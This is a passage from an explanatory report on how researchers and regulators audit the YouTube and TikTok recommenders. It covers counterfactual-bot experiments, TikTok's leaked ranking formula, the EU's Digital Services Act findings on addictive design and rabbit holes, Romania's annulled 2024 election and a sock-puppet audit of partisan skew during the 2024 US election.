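The browser extension could not show what these viewers would have watched if they had left every choice to YouTube. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, designed an experiment to find out. It works as follows:

1. The researchers started with desktop browsing records from a panel of 87,988 Americans, collected between October 2021 and December 2022. From these they took sequences of 120 videos and selected 125 sequences, 32 from people who watched mainly centrist news and 93 from people who watched far-right channels.
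2. For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the same first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same viewing history for all of them.
3. One bot then watched the next 60 videos that the real person had watched.
4. The other three followed recommendations only. One always took the top "Up next" video, one picked at random from the first 30 videos in that panel, and one picked at random from the first 15 on the homepage.
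5. The researchers gave every video the partisan score of its channel, with higher scores further to the right. They then subtracted the score of the videos that a recommendation-following bot watched from the score of those the real person watched.

Suppose the person's later videos average 0.20 and the "Up next" bot's average 0.12. The researchers would attribute the difference of 0.08 to the person's own preference. If the bot's videos were further right than the person's, the difference would be negative, which would suggest that the recommender was pulling people rightwards.

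In the experiments, run in early 2023, the difference was positive on average. The baseline estimate was 0.029 for the top "Up next" video, 0.016 for a random video from the panel and 0.047 for a random one from the homepage. For comparison, the standard deviation of the partisan scores was 0.08. The difference was small for centrist viewers and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. So, on average, a heavy far-right viewer who let YouTube choose every video would have watched more moderate videos. A further experiment with far-left histories gave a similar result.

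Because all four bots begin with the same history, the design separates the effect of following recommendations from that of what the person watched before. It does not compare YouTube with a version without recommendations, since the real person probably found some of the later videos through recommendations too. Suppose the "Up next" panel contains one far-right video among 30. A bot that picks at random will watch it about once in 30 tries, but an interested person may click on it every time. The recommendations would be moderate on average, but the recommender would still have supplied the extreme video.

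Bots also can't develop tastes, so the experiment can't measure how recommendations change people over the long term. A person's first 60 videos may reflect years of earlier recommendations, including some from before 2019, but the experiment treats the resulting taste as the person's own. The bots watched several months' worth of videos in two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

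### When a viewer loses interest

Hosseinmardi and colleagues used the same method to measure how quickly YouTube adapts to a change of interests. Bots watched either 30 or 120 videos from a far-right viewer's history and then switched to a centrist's history. On average, far-right suggestions disappeared from the "Up next" panel beside the video after 30 to 40 centrist videos. A few remained on the homepage after 90, and they faded more slowly for bots with a longer far-right history. The panel's quick response fits Chandio and colleagues' finding that the latest video has an outsized influence. An audit that recorded only this panel would overestimate how quickly YouTube adapts.

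Few people will watch 30 videos to correct their recommendations, and YouTube provides feedback buttons for this, such as "Not interested". In 2022 the Mozilla Foundation, which is linked to the Firefox browser, studied these buttons with volunteers who shared their recommendations. It concluded that the buttons had a limited effect and most unwanted videos still got through. The test was realistic because the volunteers were rejecting videos they really did not want. But they chose to take part, so they may not be typical users, and someone still had to decide which later videos were similar enough to count as failures.

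Sock puppets give researchers more control. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023), the researchers first filled each sock puppet's recommendations with videos on a chosen topic, then had it repeat a single method of removing them. They recorded the top ten recommendations on the homepage and beside a video at three points in the test. This design can show how one button affects recommendations on one topic, but not whether ordinary viewers know about the button or would keep pressing it.

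### Browsing outside YouTube

The browsing study took people's reading on other sites as a sign of their existing tastes. That inference is weaker if YouTube uses data about the same reading to choose recommendations. According to its privacy policy, Google collects information about activity on other sites that use its services and can use it to personalise content.

Chouaki, Nazir and Siby (2026), in *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube Political and Misinformation Recommendations*, tested whether tracking across websites affects what YouTube recommends on these topics. Each sock puppet first watched one sports video, because YouTube showed no homepage recommendations without any history. It then visited 20 news articles, returned to YouTube and recorded the homepage, repeating this daily for five days. Some sock puppets used Chrome with its default settings, which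 allow cross-site tracking, and others used Brave, which blocks it.

In a first test with 100 sock puppets, the videos recommended in Chrome became slightly more similar to claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated false. The increase was 0.0134 on a scale where 1 means two texts have the same representation. Recommendations in Brave showed no such increase. The result is preliminary, and the measure compares subject matter rather than opinion, so a video that debunks a false claim may score as high as one that repeats it. If larger tests confirm the effect, bots that copy only someone's YouTube history lack information that the recommender uses.

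This is probably also the only one of these tests run after YouTube adopted PLUM, its language-model system. The earlier findings may not apply to that system.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

Watching more partisan videos does not necessarily make viewers more partisan. To test whether viewers' opinions changed, Liu and colleagues built a video site that looked like YouTube and used real YouTube videos and recommendations. They ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

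In the first three experiments, participants watched an opening video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose the next video from four recommendations, up to four times. For one group, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video just watched. The other group got two from each side. The researchers collected the gun-control data from June 2021 and the minimum-wage data from April 2022.

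The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Among people who got them, conservatives chose liberal videos 12 percentage points less often, and liberals chose liberal videos 6 points more often. Opinions hardly changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only significant effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video, both in the third experiment. The fourth experiment, in May 2024, showed people a fixed sequence of videos about the minimum wage. Sequences that became more extreme had no more effect on opinions than sequences that stayed at the same level.

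The researchers assigned the recommendations at random, as in the studies with CVs. But participants in the first three experiments averaged only about 23 minutes on the site, and the recommendations did not draw on their personal histories. For ethical reasons, the researchers also avoided subjects such as white nationalism, which are central to fears of radicalisation. The results are good evidence against a large, immediate effect on most people's views of gun control or the minimum wage, but much weaker evidence about someone who spends a year watching white nationalists.

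### What would settle the disagreement

There is good evidence that viewers' choices explain most exposure to extreme channels on YouTube between 2020 and 2023. Chen and colleagues found that subscribers accounted for most viewing of these channels, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues found that bots watched more centrist videos when YouTube's recommendations determined what they watched. The two teams used different methods with different weaknesses, so the same error is unlikely to explain both results.

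None of this rules out serious harm to a small number of people. If recommendations moved 1 per cent of Liu and colleagues' participants halfway across the opinion scale and had no effect on anyone else, the average would shift by 0.005. The smallest effect that their first three experiments could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. Samples of heavy viewers are also small. Hosseinmardi and colleagues found only 90 people in a panel of almost 88,000 whose viewing histories fitted their far-right category.

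YouTube's own records would cover every heavy viewer. If exposure data also included subscription dates, researchers could see whether people first came across an extremist channel through a recommendation, a search or an outside link, and what else YouTube had offered them at the time. If the company still has such records from before January 2019, researchers could also use them to test Tufekci's claim about the system she described, which outsiders cannot recreate.

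Viewing records alone would not show what people would have watched under a different recommender. Researchers would also need results from YouTube's live experiments, covering months of viewing and reporting the heaviest viewers of extreme channels separately. In 2019, YouTube changed how it recommended borderline videos. If it withheld those changes from a randomly chosen group, comparing that group with everyone else would come closest to showing whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos. Viewing records would still not reveal what people believed, so researchers would also have to survey some of the same users, with their consent, before and after the experiment.

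## TikTok's For You feed: leaked documents, company statements and the EU's findings

Much of what outsiders know about TikTok's recommender comes from internal documents that the company did not mean to release, whereas Google chose what to publish about YouTube's. A leak in 2021 revealed a simplified version of TikTok's ranking formula, and a lawsuit in 2024 exposed parts of the company's internal research. EU investigators have also obtained internal documents and data, but have published only short accounts of their findings.

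### The leaked formula

In December 2021 the *New York Times* reported on an internal TikTok document, reportedly titled "TikTok Algo 101", that engineers in Beijing had written to explain the recommender to colleagues without technical training. According to *What Makes TikTok Tick*, the employee who leaked it was disturbed that TikTok was distributing videos that could encourage self-harm. Gizmodo reported that a TikTok spokesperson had confirmed the document was genuine.

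The *Times* article, by Smith, in *How TikTok reads your mind*, gave the document's formula for the ranking score:

P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

Each P is the predicted probability that the user will take an action, such as liking or playing the video. E(playtime) is the predicted time the user will spend watching it. Each V is the value TikTok gives to that action or to watch time, so a large V(comment) would favour videos the user is likely to comment on.

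The following example uses invented numbers.

| | Video A | Video B | Value (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Chance of a comment | 0.02 | 0.005 | 20 |
| Expected playtime | 8 seconds | 20 seconds | 0.1 per second |
| Chance of a play | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Ranking score | 2.7 | 3.2 | |

Video A scores 1.0 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.5 = 2.7. Video B scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 2.0 + 0.8 = 3.2 and comes first, mostly because the user is likely to watch it for longer. If TikTok halved the value of playtime, A would score 2.3 and B 2.2, so A would come first even with the same predictions about the user.

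Outsiders don't have the values. With them, a researcher could work out how much viewing TikTok treats as equal to a like, which is 100 seconds in this example. Google's papers also leave out the weights for YouTube.

The document simplified the formula for beginners, and TikTok may have changed it since. Julian McAuley, a computer scientist at the University of California San Diego who reviewed the document for the *Times*, said it gave little detail about how TikTok makes its predictions. FlowingData's *TikTok algorithms work because of a lot of data* (2021) quotes him as calling the method "totally reasonable, but traditional stuff". He thought TikTok's advantage came from its vast amount of data and highly engaged users. If so, a rival would gain little from seeing the formula.

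The feed depends on more than this score. The document listed four goals for the algorithm: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value. It said that a user who kept getting the same kind of video "would quickly get bored and close the app". To prevent this, TikTok might insert a "forced recommendation" of something new, according to *Tiktok algorithm explained leak how it works* (2021). TikTok therefore has a commercial reason to vary the feed, but this reason is weakest for people who don't get bored, such as someone who watches one video about sadness after another and shows no sign of wanting to leave.

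### Rapid retraining and manual boosts

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022), a paper by engineers at TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, describes a recommender that learns from users within minutes. It says that ByteDance uses the system in BytePlus Recommend, a product for other businesses, and does not mention TikTok. The paper is good evidence of what ByteDance can do, but it may not describe the For You feed.

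Monolith stores a separate vector for each user and each item, and a neural network uses these vectors to make predictions. When a user clicks on or likes something, the system combines that action with the data it had on the user and the item at the time to make a training example. It uses these examples to update a training copy of the model. Every few minutes, it sends the vectors that have changed to the live model. It updates the rest of the network, which changes more slowly, only once a day. This keeps the frequent updates small. The engineers calculate that 100,000 changed vectors would take up about 400 megabytes, while a whole model is usually several terabytes.

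ByteDance researchers tested the value of fast updates on a public set of advertising clicks. They measured the chance that the model would score a randomly chosen advertisement that someone clicked above one that nobody clicked. That chance was about 79.4 per cent without updates, 79.66 per cent with updates every five hours and 79.80 per cent with updates every half hour. The gain was much larger in a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, where updating improved the same measure by 14 to 18 per cent on each of seven days. Neither test involved a feed of videos.

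If the For You feed works in a similar way, two sock puppets that run the same script an hour apart are using slightly different recommenders. Researchers would need to run accounts they want to compare at the same time, and might also need to keep them active. Monolith deletes vectors that have gone unused for a set period and doesn't create one for a user or item that has appeared only a few times, so a new or inactive sock puppet could get less personalised recommendations than a real user with the same tastes.

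*Forbes* reported in January 2023 that TikTok employees could also manually push chosen videos into people's For You feeds, a practice known inside the company as "heating". An auditor who used sock puppet accounts and found that TikTok was promoting a certain singer or politician would need the company's log of manual boosts to tell whether the software or an employee was responsible.

### What Kentucky's complaint exposed

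In October 2024 Kentucky, 12 other states and the District of Columbia sued TikTok, alleging that it designed the app to addict children and misled the public about the risks. Kentucky had blacked out parts of its complaint, but Kentucky Public Radio found that anyone could read them by copying the text and pasting it elsewhere. After the station reported this, the state's attorney general persuaded the court to seal the whole complaint, according to Michigan Public (2024).

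One of the hidden passages was about the For You feed. An internal report noted a high "volume of ... not attractive subjects" in the feed, and the complaint alleges that TikTok then changed the algorithm to show fewer of them (ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*). OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) said that TikTok retooled the algorithm to amplify people it considered beautiful. WKYU (2024) wrote only that the wording "seems to suggest" a deliberate change.

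All three accounts rely on the state's description of the report. They do not specify when TikTok made the change, whether people or software judged who was attractive, or how much the change affected anyone's reach. TikTok told Michigan Public's reporters that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context.

Outsiders would find such a change very hard to detect. Researchers could ask volunteers to rate the people in a sample of videos and compare the ratings with view counts. But if viewers are more likely to like or finish videos of attractive people, the recommender will favour those videos even without a rule about looks. To separate the effect of a rule from the effect of viewers' preferences, researchers would need TikTok's record of changes to the algorithm and data from before and after this change.

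The complaint also quoted the company's head of research and development, who wrote about tools that help people limit their screen time and said TikTok could "accept a 5% drop in stay time" for groups such as minors and excessive users. Chapman and Steinberg (2026), in *Measuring Risk*, read this as a limit on how well the tools could work. They combined it with another internal document, which showed that the 10 per cent of 13- to 17-year-olds who used TikTok most spent more than 242 minutes a day on it. A 5 per cent cut would save someone at that level about 12 minutes a day.

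Chapman and Steinberg caution that most of the documents released so far support the plaintiffs' case, and that some are old or cover only American users. Even so, the documents show that TikTok runs experiments on how its safety tools affect viewing. Outsiders had no access to those results before the lawsuits.

### What EU law requires

The Commission designated TikTok a very large online platform on 25 April 2023, according to *TikTok under the DSA* (2026). Four articles of the DSA matter most for its feed:

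- Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must name the most significant criteria, give reasons for their relative importance and describe any options users have to change them.
- Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.
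- Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess their systemic risks every year, including how the design of their recommenders contributes to them.
- Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective.

Article 27 does not require numbers. In the example above, TikTok could probably comply by saying that it considers playtime, likes and comments, and explaining why playtime matters most. A reader still could not tell whether A or B comes first.

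Article 38 is more useful to an auditor because it provides a second feed to compare with the personalised one. A researcher could record both feeds on the same account and count how many more videos about dieting, for example, appear in the personalised one. But the law doesn't specify how a platform should rank videos without profiling, so some of the difference may come from other features of the second feed. The platform also doesn't have to make the feed without profiling the default.

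The Commission has based its case about TikTok's design on Articles 34 and 35, which concern a recommender's effects on people rather than how well the company explains it.

### The finding on addictive design

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. On 6 February 2026, it published a preliminary finding that the app's addictive design broke EU law. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender. It argued that these features constantly "reward" people with new videos, which encourages them to keep scrolling on "autopilot" and may lead to compulsive use.

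According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok's risk assessment disregarded important signs of compulsive use, including how long minors spent on the app at night and how often people opened it. The Commission also found that users could easily dismiss the screen-time tools and that parental controls took time and skill to set up. It wanted TikTok to adapt the recommender, introduce effective breaks and disable infinite scroll "over time".

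American court papers suggest that TikTok had at least some of the missing information. Chapman and Steinberg cite internal studies which found that 19 per cent of users aged 13 to 15, and 25 per cent of those aged 16 and 17, were active between midnight and 5 a.m. The figures may not cover Europe, but TikTok can presumably count night-time users there too.

TikTok called the Commission's account "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge it by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

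### The finding on rabbit holes

The European Commission's preliminary finding, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, published on 6 November 2026, states that the more a user interacts with one type of video, the more similar videos the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the videos are about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image. A rabbit hole here is mainly repetition and does not require increasingly extreme videos, unlike in the debate about YouTube and radicalisation.

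*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'* (Martin, 2026) cites officials who said investigators had deliberately left out videos that were illegal or broke TikTok's rules. The investigators looked at trends such as "what I eat in a day" and "SkinnyTok", where one video may be harmless but watching hundreds may not be. Moderators can't solve this problem by applying the rules more strictly, because every video complies with them.

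The Commission mainly objects to how TikTok interprets behaviour. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the press release as saying that the system treats repeated watching or liking as a positive sign of interest. But a teenager with an eating disorder may watch a weight-loss video to the end because it upsets her. *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026), from the German digital-rights group Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie, points out that some people like or share a video because they think its subject deserves attention, not because they want to see more of it.

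TikTok users can mark a video "not interested", but the Commission found that this may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm prioritises viewing time "over their choice to see less of certain content". Officials added that the button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly. Volunteers in Mozilla's study of YouTube's feedback buttons had a similar experience.

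The leaked formula has no term for the "not interested" button, but the earlier example can illustrate how viewing time might outweigh it. Suppose video B is about dieting, and pressing the button on similar videos lowers B's score by 0.4. B would still score 2.8 and rank above A, because its expected playtime alone adds 2.0. The real system may produce this result differently.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on preferences that users state explicitly, stop using viewing time to recommend videos, make the controls easier to find and test the algorithm regularly. In the example, setting playtime's value to zero would lower A's score to 1.9 and B's to 1.2, so A would come first. But the remaining terms would still reward engagement, and a user who often likes dieting videos could still get a long run of them. TikTok would also lose a lot of information about people who rarely like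 or comment, and would have to ask them what they want or accept less accurate predictions.

### How strong the Commission's evidence is

Investigators examined about 20,000 videos and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. They also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, but one official told Martin that the tests "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm". That is plausible for the claim about repetition, because an investigator can press "not interested" on dieting videos and count how many appear afterwards without knowing the algorithm.

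The claim that viewing time takes priority is about how the system works internally, so it needs stronger evidence. Sock puppet accounts could provide some if they pressed the button equally often but watched the unwanted videos for different lengths of time. Internal documents could settle the matter more directly. The Commission has not said publicly which kind of evidence it relied on for this claim.

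Officials said they were keeping their specific testing methods secret so that platforms could not game them. Companies use much the same argument to protect their ranking systems, and in both cases the secrecy limits outside checks. Outside researchers can't repeat the Commission's tests, and the public does not know how many unwanted videos remained after someone used the button. TikTok has the right to examine the Commission's evidence, so it can check the work in more detail than anyone else outside the Commission.

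### TikTok's own assessment of repetition

TikTok and the Commission agree on more than their public statements suggest. In its 2025 risk report, which the DSA required it to publish, TikTok calls repeated exposure to similar videos "Concentrated Content". As Isola (2026) shows in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the company accepts in the report that recommendations based on past engagement may narrow what people see, and that repeated viewing may harm their well-being even when the videos follow the rules.

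TikTok's main remedy is what it calls dispersion. It uses models to try to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on certain themes, such as extreme dieting and mental health. The report doesn't say how much repetition TikTok tolerates, only that the company "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

Without that number, outsiders can't tell what dispersion is supposed to achieve. Suppose a teenager's next 90 videos include 30 about weight loss. TikTok could spread them out so that no two appeared in a row, and the teenager would still see all 30. A limit on the total would protect her more than a limit on consecutive videos, but both would fit the report's description.

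The report rates severity as "Medium-High" and probability as "Likely", which gives a "Medium-High" risk before such measures and "Medium" afterwards. These ratings cover the whole category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, so a reader cannot tell whether the risk from repetition fell, or by how much.

Isola points out that the evidence for the lower rating does not measure repetition either. TikTok cites the videos it removed after users reported them between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025. Chapman and Steinberg give the totals as 20,766 under its policy on suicide and self-harm and 57,325 under its policy on dangerous activities and challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok allows. If TikTok removed one of the teenager's 30 weight-loss videos for breaking a rule, the count of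 removals would go up by one and she would still see the other 29.

TikTok also reports that 2,619,937 users in the EU had filtered out hashtags or keywords by March 2025. That is less than 6 per cent of its users there, since a very large platform has more than 45 million a month. The figure counts the people who tried the filter, but doesn't measure whether it worked. A better measure would compare the share of recommendations on a subject before and after someone filtered it.

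TikTok may already have the data to test dispersion properly. Martin describes a Bloomberg report on an internal review, which revealed that about 10 per cent of TikTok's users were in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. If TikTok chose the group at random, comparing its feeds with everyone else's would show how much the changes reduced repetition. One user in the control group, a 16-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The changes might not have saved him, but his death shows why researchers should be wary of asking platforms to run experiments that withhold safety features.

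### TikTok's reply and the state of the case

TikTok rejected the November finding as "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it misrepresented the platform's architecture, according to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. The company said it gave users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. In the quoted statement, TikTok did not specify which parts of the Commission's account were wrong or give figures on how well the controls work.

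The company can now study the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators before it decides. If it confirms the breach, it can fine the company up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie puts the maximum at roughly 10 billion euros, based on ByteDance's turnover. This figure is an estimate because ByteDance doesn't publish its revenue.

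The November finding was the fifth preliminary finding in proceedings that also cover the protection of minors and researchers' access to public data. TikTok settled the advertising transparency part of the case with binding commitments in December 2025. When the rabbit-hole finding came out, the Commission had not yet made a final decision on the design of the app or the feed. It could order interim measures if it saw a risk of serious harm to users.

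In September 2026 the Commission also proposed the KIDS Act, which would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials told Martin that the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. It would also apply to other platforms, even if the Commission had not shown that their feeds led children into rabbit holes.

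## TikTok and elections: Romania and the United States in 2024

The Commission has a separate case against TikTok about elections, prompted by a presidential vote in Romania. The dispute is over why one candidate's videos reached so many people. In the United States, researchers used sock puppet accounts during the 2024 campaign and measured a partisan gap in the For You feed. In both countries, outsiders could see a lopsided result but could not identify its cause.

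### The annulled vote in Romania

On 24 November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an independent far-right candidate friendly to Russia, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He had polled in single digits and declared that he had spent nothing on his campaign, according to *Romania targeted by ‘aggressive’ Russian cyber attacks during elections, security reports say*. The broadcaster RFE/RL reported that he had reached millions of people through TikTok. He was due to face Elena Lasconi, a pro-European liberal, in a run-off on 8 December.

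Four days after the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election, the country's Supreme Council of National Defence said a candidate had gained "massive exposure" because TikTok had not marked him as a political candidate (Romania Insider, *Romanian authorities reveal massive financing for pro-Russian presidential candidate Calin Georgescu*). President Klaus Iohannis declassified the intelligence notes on the campaign on 4 December. Two days later, the constitutional court unanimously annulled the first round, partly because of those notes (Albert 2024, *TikTok and the Romanian elections*).

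On 2 October, well before the vote, the Commission asked TikTok about its recommender's role in elections, and it asked for more information on 29 November. On 5 December it issued a retention order, which obliges a company to keep records it might otherwise delete. According to the European Commission's *Commission, online platforms and civil society increase monitoring during Romanian elections* (2024), TikTok had to preserve documents on how its recommender works and how it handles coordinated manipulation. It also had to keep records of systematic breaches of its ban on using monetisation features to promote politics. Euronews (2024) reported that the order applied to national elections up to 31 March 2025, including those in Germany and Croatia. According to LatestLY, TikTok said it was already cooperating and wanted to establish the facts after "speculation and inaccurate reports".

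The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December. It suspects that TikTok failed to assess and reduce the risks from paid political content and from coordinated or automated accounts manipulating its recommender (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The case is narrower than the public argument about the election, because the Commission could find that TikTok managed these risks badly without establishing how many of Georgescu's views were artificial.

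### Four explanations for one candidate's reach

Users would see much the same thing on their phones, a stream of Georgescu videos with high view counts, whether the cause was coordinated accounts, secretly paid influencers, real popularity or the recommender's own ranking. These causes can also reinforce one another. For example, if 1,000 people see a new video and 30 like it, the rate is 3 per cent. If 100 coordinated accounts also watch and like it, the rate rises to 130 in 1,100, or almost 12 per cent. A ranking formula that favours videos with more likes may then show it to many more people, some of whom like it sincerely.

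The main evidence for coordinated accounts is a note by Romania's domestic intelligence service, the SRI (2024). It describes a network of 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active on 11 November, two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 dated back as far as 2016 and had done almost nothing until then. Every account had its own IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. VSquare, an investigative outlet, reported this as a way to avoid detection, but 25,000 unconnected supporters would also have separate addresses. The sudden activation is better evidence of coordination, although the 797 old accounts made up only 3 per cent of the network.

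Coordination did take place outside TikTok. Albert describes an investigation by DFRLab, a research group, which found that organisers on the messaging app Telegram had sent material to thousands of "volunteers". They told the volunteers to personalise it before posting, which helped stop filters from flagging it as spam. Albert notes that this is not necessarily illegal. The videos would look the same whether the volunteers were real supporters in an organised campaign or fake accounts controlled by one operator.

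TikTok has consistently denied finding the network. A second SRI (2024) note reports that the company's representatives told the service they had found Telegram and Discord channels where people discussed how to coordinate and avoid being blocked, but no direct link between the accounts. TikTok later told Romania and the Commission that it had "not found, nor been presented with, any evidence" that 25,000 accounts formed a coordinated network, according to bne IntelliNews' *US Republicans accuse European Commission of election interference*.

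That statement became public because the US House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed it. The committee's *New Report Exposes European Commission Decade-Long Campaign to Censor American Speech* (2026) announced a staff report on the documents. The report blamed the EU, rather than Russia, for interfering in the vote, according to Ernst's *US report accuses European Commission of interference in 2024 Romanian elections* (2026). The committee was arguing a political case, and TikTok had an interest in denying that it had missed a network of this size. TikTok's denial also covers only that network, and the company says it removed six covert influence networks aimed at Romanians in 2024, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

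The evidence of payment is more concrete. Agerpres' *Declassified documents from CSAT/Romania* (2024) put the financing of Georgescu's TikTok campaign at one million euros, and OCCRP's *EU to Investigate TikTok Over Romania’s Cancelled Presidential Elections* described undeclared endorsements worth more than that. TikTok bans political advertising, so influencers who took money to promote a candidate broke its rules and hid the payment from viewers.

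It is less clear what the money bought. *Zero evidence* (2025), a Brussels Signal opinion piece hostile to the annulment, found in the notes $381,000 in payments to influencers and 100 influencer accounts paid to spread three hashtags that did not mention Georgescu. It found no suggestion of foreign funding. The piece is partisan, but its point about the hashtags matters because paying for a general election message would have a different effect from paying for an endorsement.

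Nobody has published a measurement of Georgescu's organic popularity. He won real votes, but they don't show how his voters first came across him. According to the second SRI note, TikTok had noticed a campaign to promote him as early as 2020 and reported it internally as suspicious in 2021. He therefore had promoters on the app for years before the election, whether or not they were genuine supporters.

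The best outside evidence on whether TikTok's recommender amplified a candidate is an experiment by the campaign group Global Witness. Albert reports that the For You feed strongly favoured Georgescu over Lasconi, but leaves open how far this was due to manipulation or ordinary user behaviour. A recommender that learns from engagement will favour whichever candidate is getting more of it, whatever the reason. The defence council's separate complaint about the missing candidate label concerns how TikTok applied its rules to an account. The label would affect reach only if TikTok treated labelled accounts differently.

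Almost two years after the vote, the Commission had not reached a conclusion, and the DSA sets no deadline for one. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 8 October 2026 that the Commission was asking TikTok for a large amount of information and evidence, and that more might come from other European elections. The rabbit-hole finding of November 2026 is part of the older case and did not deal with the Romanian election.

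### Sock puppets in the American campaign

Investigators in Romania had to work out after the vote what had happened, but in the United States a team at New York University Abu Dhabi began recording TikTok's recommendations six months before election day. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes the team's 27 weeks of tests between 30 April and 11 November 2024.

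Each week the researchers set up 21 new accounts, each on its own phone and with a stated age of 22 to 24. They used false GPS locations and their own servers to make the phones appear to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Each state had three Democratic and three Republican accounts, and Georgia also had three neutral ones.

Each partisan account first watched up to 400 videos, for a minute each, from eight channels that supported its party. The researchers had paired Democratic and Republican channels with similar numbers of followers and likes, so that neither side trained on more popular material. After a one-day pause, each account spent six days on the For You feed, watching ten videos an hour for up to ten seconds each. Neutral accounts started on the feed without first watching partisan channels.

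Of 567 runs, 323 were usable (108 in New York, 84 in Texas and 131 in Georgia). Some of the other runs failed because TikTok suspended the accounts as bots, or because the Texas phones lost their internet connection in late July when nobody was available to fix them. The researchers compared Democratic and Republican accounts in pairs, and cut the longer record in each pair to the length of the shorter one. They had planned to exclude any account that watched fewer than 500 videos, but lowered the minimum to 150 because the bots watched fewer than expected.

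The accounts received 284,093 recommendations. The researchers classified the 23 per cent of distinct videos that had an English transcript. They used two language models to classify whether each transcript was political and whether it supported or attacked either party, and a third to settle disagreements. Three politics students checked the method on 500 transcripts. The researchers also labelled a sample of videos without transcripts and judged them similar to those with transcripts, but the method still missed messages in Spanish or conveyed by pictures.

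Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more videos favouring their own side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more favouring the other side. These must be percentage points, because the detailed figures differ by far more than 7.5 per cent in relative terms. Democratic accounts saw attacks on their own party 14.2 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for Republican accounts. Videos praising the other party were rare for both, at 2.9 and 2.3 per cent respectively, so most of the imbalance came from anti-Democratic videos.

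### Whether popularity explains the gap

The skew towards Republican videos was substantially larger than Ibrahim and colleagues' models predicted from popularity alone. Their 48 models simulated a feed that chose videos only by public measures such as likes, plays, comments and followers. If Republican videos had 60 per cent of all likes, for example, a feed that picked videos in proportion to likes would be 60 per cent Republican. Even on the combined measure that most favoured Republican videos, their lead would have had to be 9.4 times as large to account for the actual skew.

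Which side was more popular depends on the measure. *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, gives totals for the 50 largest channels on each side.

| | Democratic channels | Republican channels |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 66.8 million | 87.3 million |
| Likes | 2.6 billion | 1.78 billion |
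| Videos | 83,703 | 48,642 |
| Likes per video (calculated from the rows above) | about 31,000 | about 37,000 |

None of these measures includes how long people watched, which TikTok does not publish and which its leaked ranking formula rewards directly.

### Why a skewed feed does not show intent

A recommender with no rule about politics could produce the same gap. After the first day, the bots watched every video for roughly the same time, so they gave TikTok little new information about their tastes. The recommender probably relied on what people with similar histories had watched. If real Democrats often watch attacks on their party to the end, out of anger or curiosity, and Republicans swipe past attacks on theirs, a new account that resembles a Democrat's will get more videos attacking its party. Ibrahim and colleagues looked for such a pattern in the comments under videos and did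 not find one, but people can watch without commenting.

The kinds of channels on each side could also have affected the result. Eight of the 12 Democratic channels used for training belonged to office holders, while the Republican ones leaned towards independent creators. People who follow a senator may have different habits from people who follow an influencer, so TikTok may have grouped the two sets of bots by more than politics. The Republican training videos also contained somewhat more attacks, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* acknowledges both problems and says the researchers cannot tell whether the result came from deliberate design or from the system's response to the content around it. The same team had earlier found a left-wing skew on YouTube, which makes it hard to attribute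 the TikTok result to their own politics.

TikTok objects to audits like this, saying that bots do not behave like people. These bots never liked, searched or skipped, and each account lasted only a week, so the gap may be quite different in size for someone who has used the app for years. The bots' unrealistic behavior is a weaker explanation for why the gap exists, since Democratic and Republican bots followed the same script.

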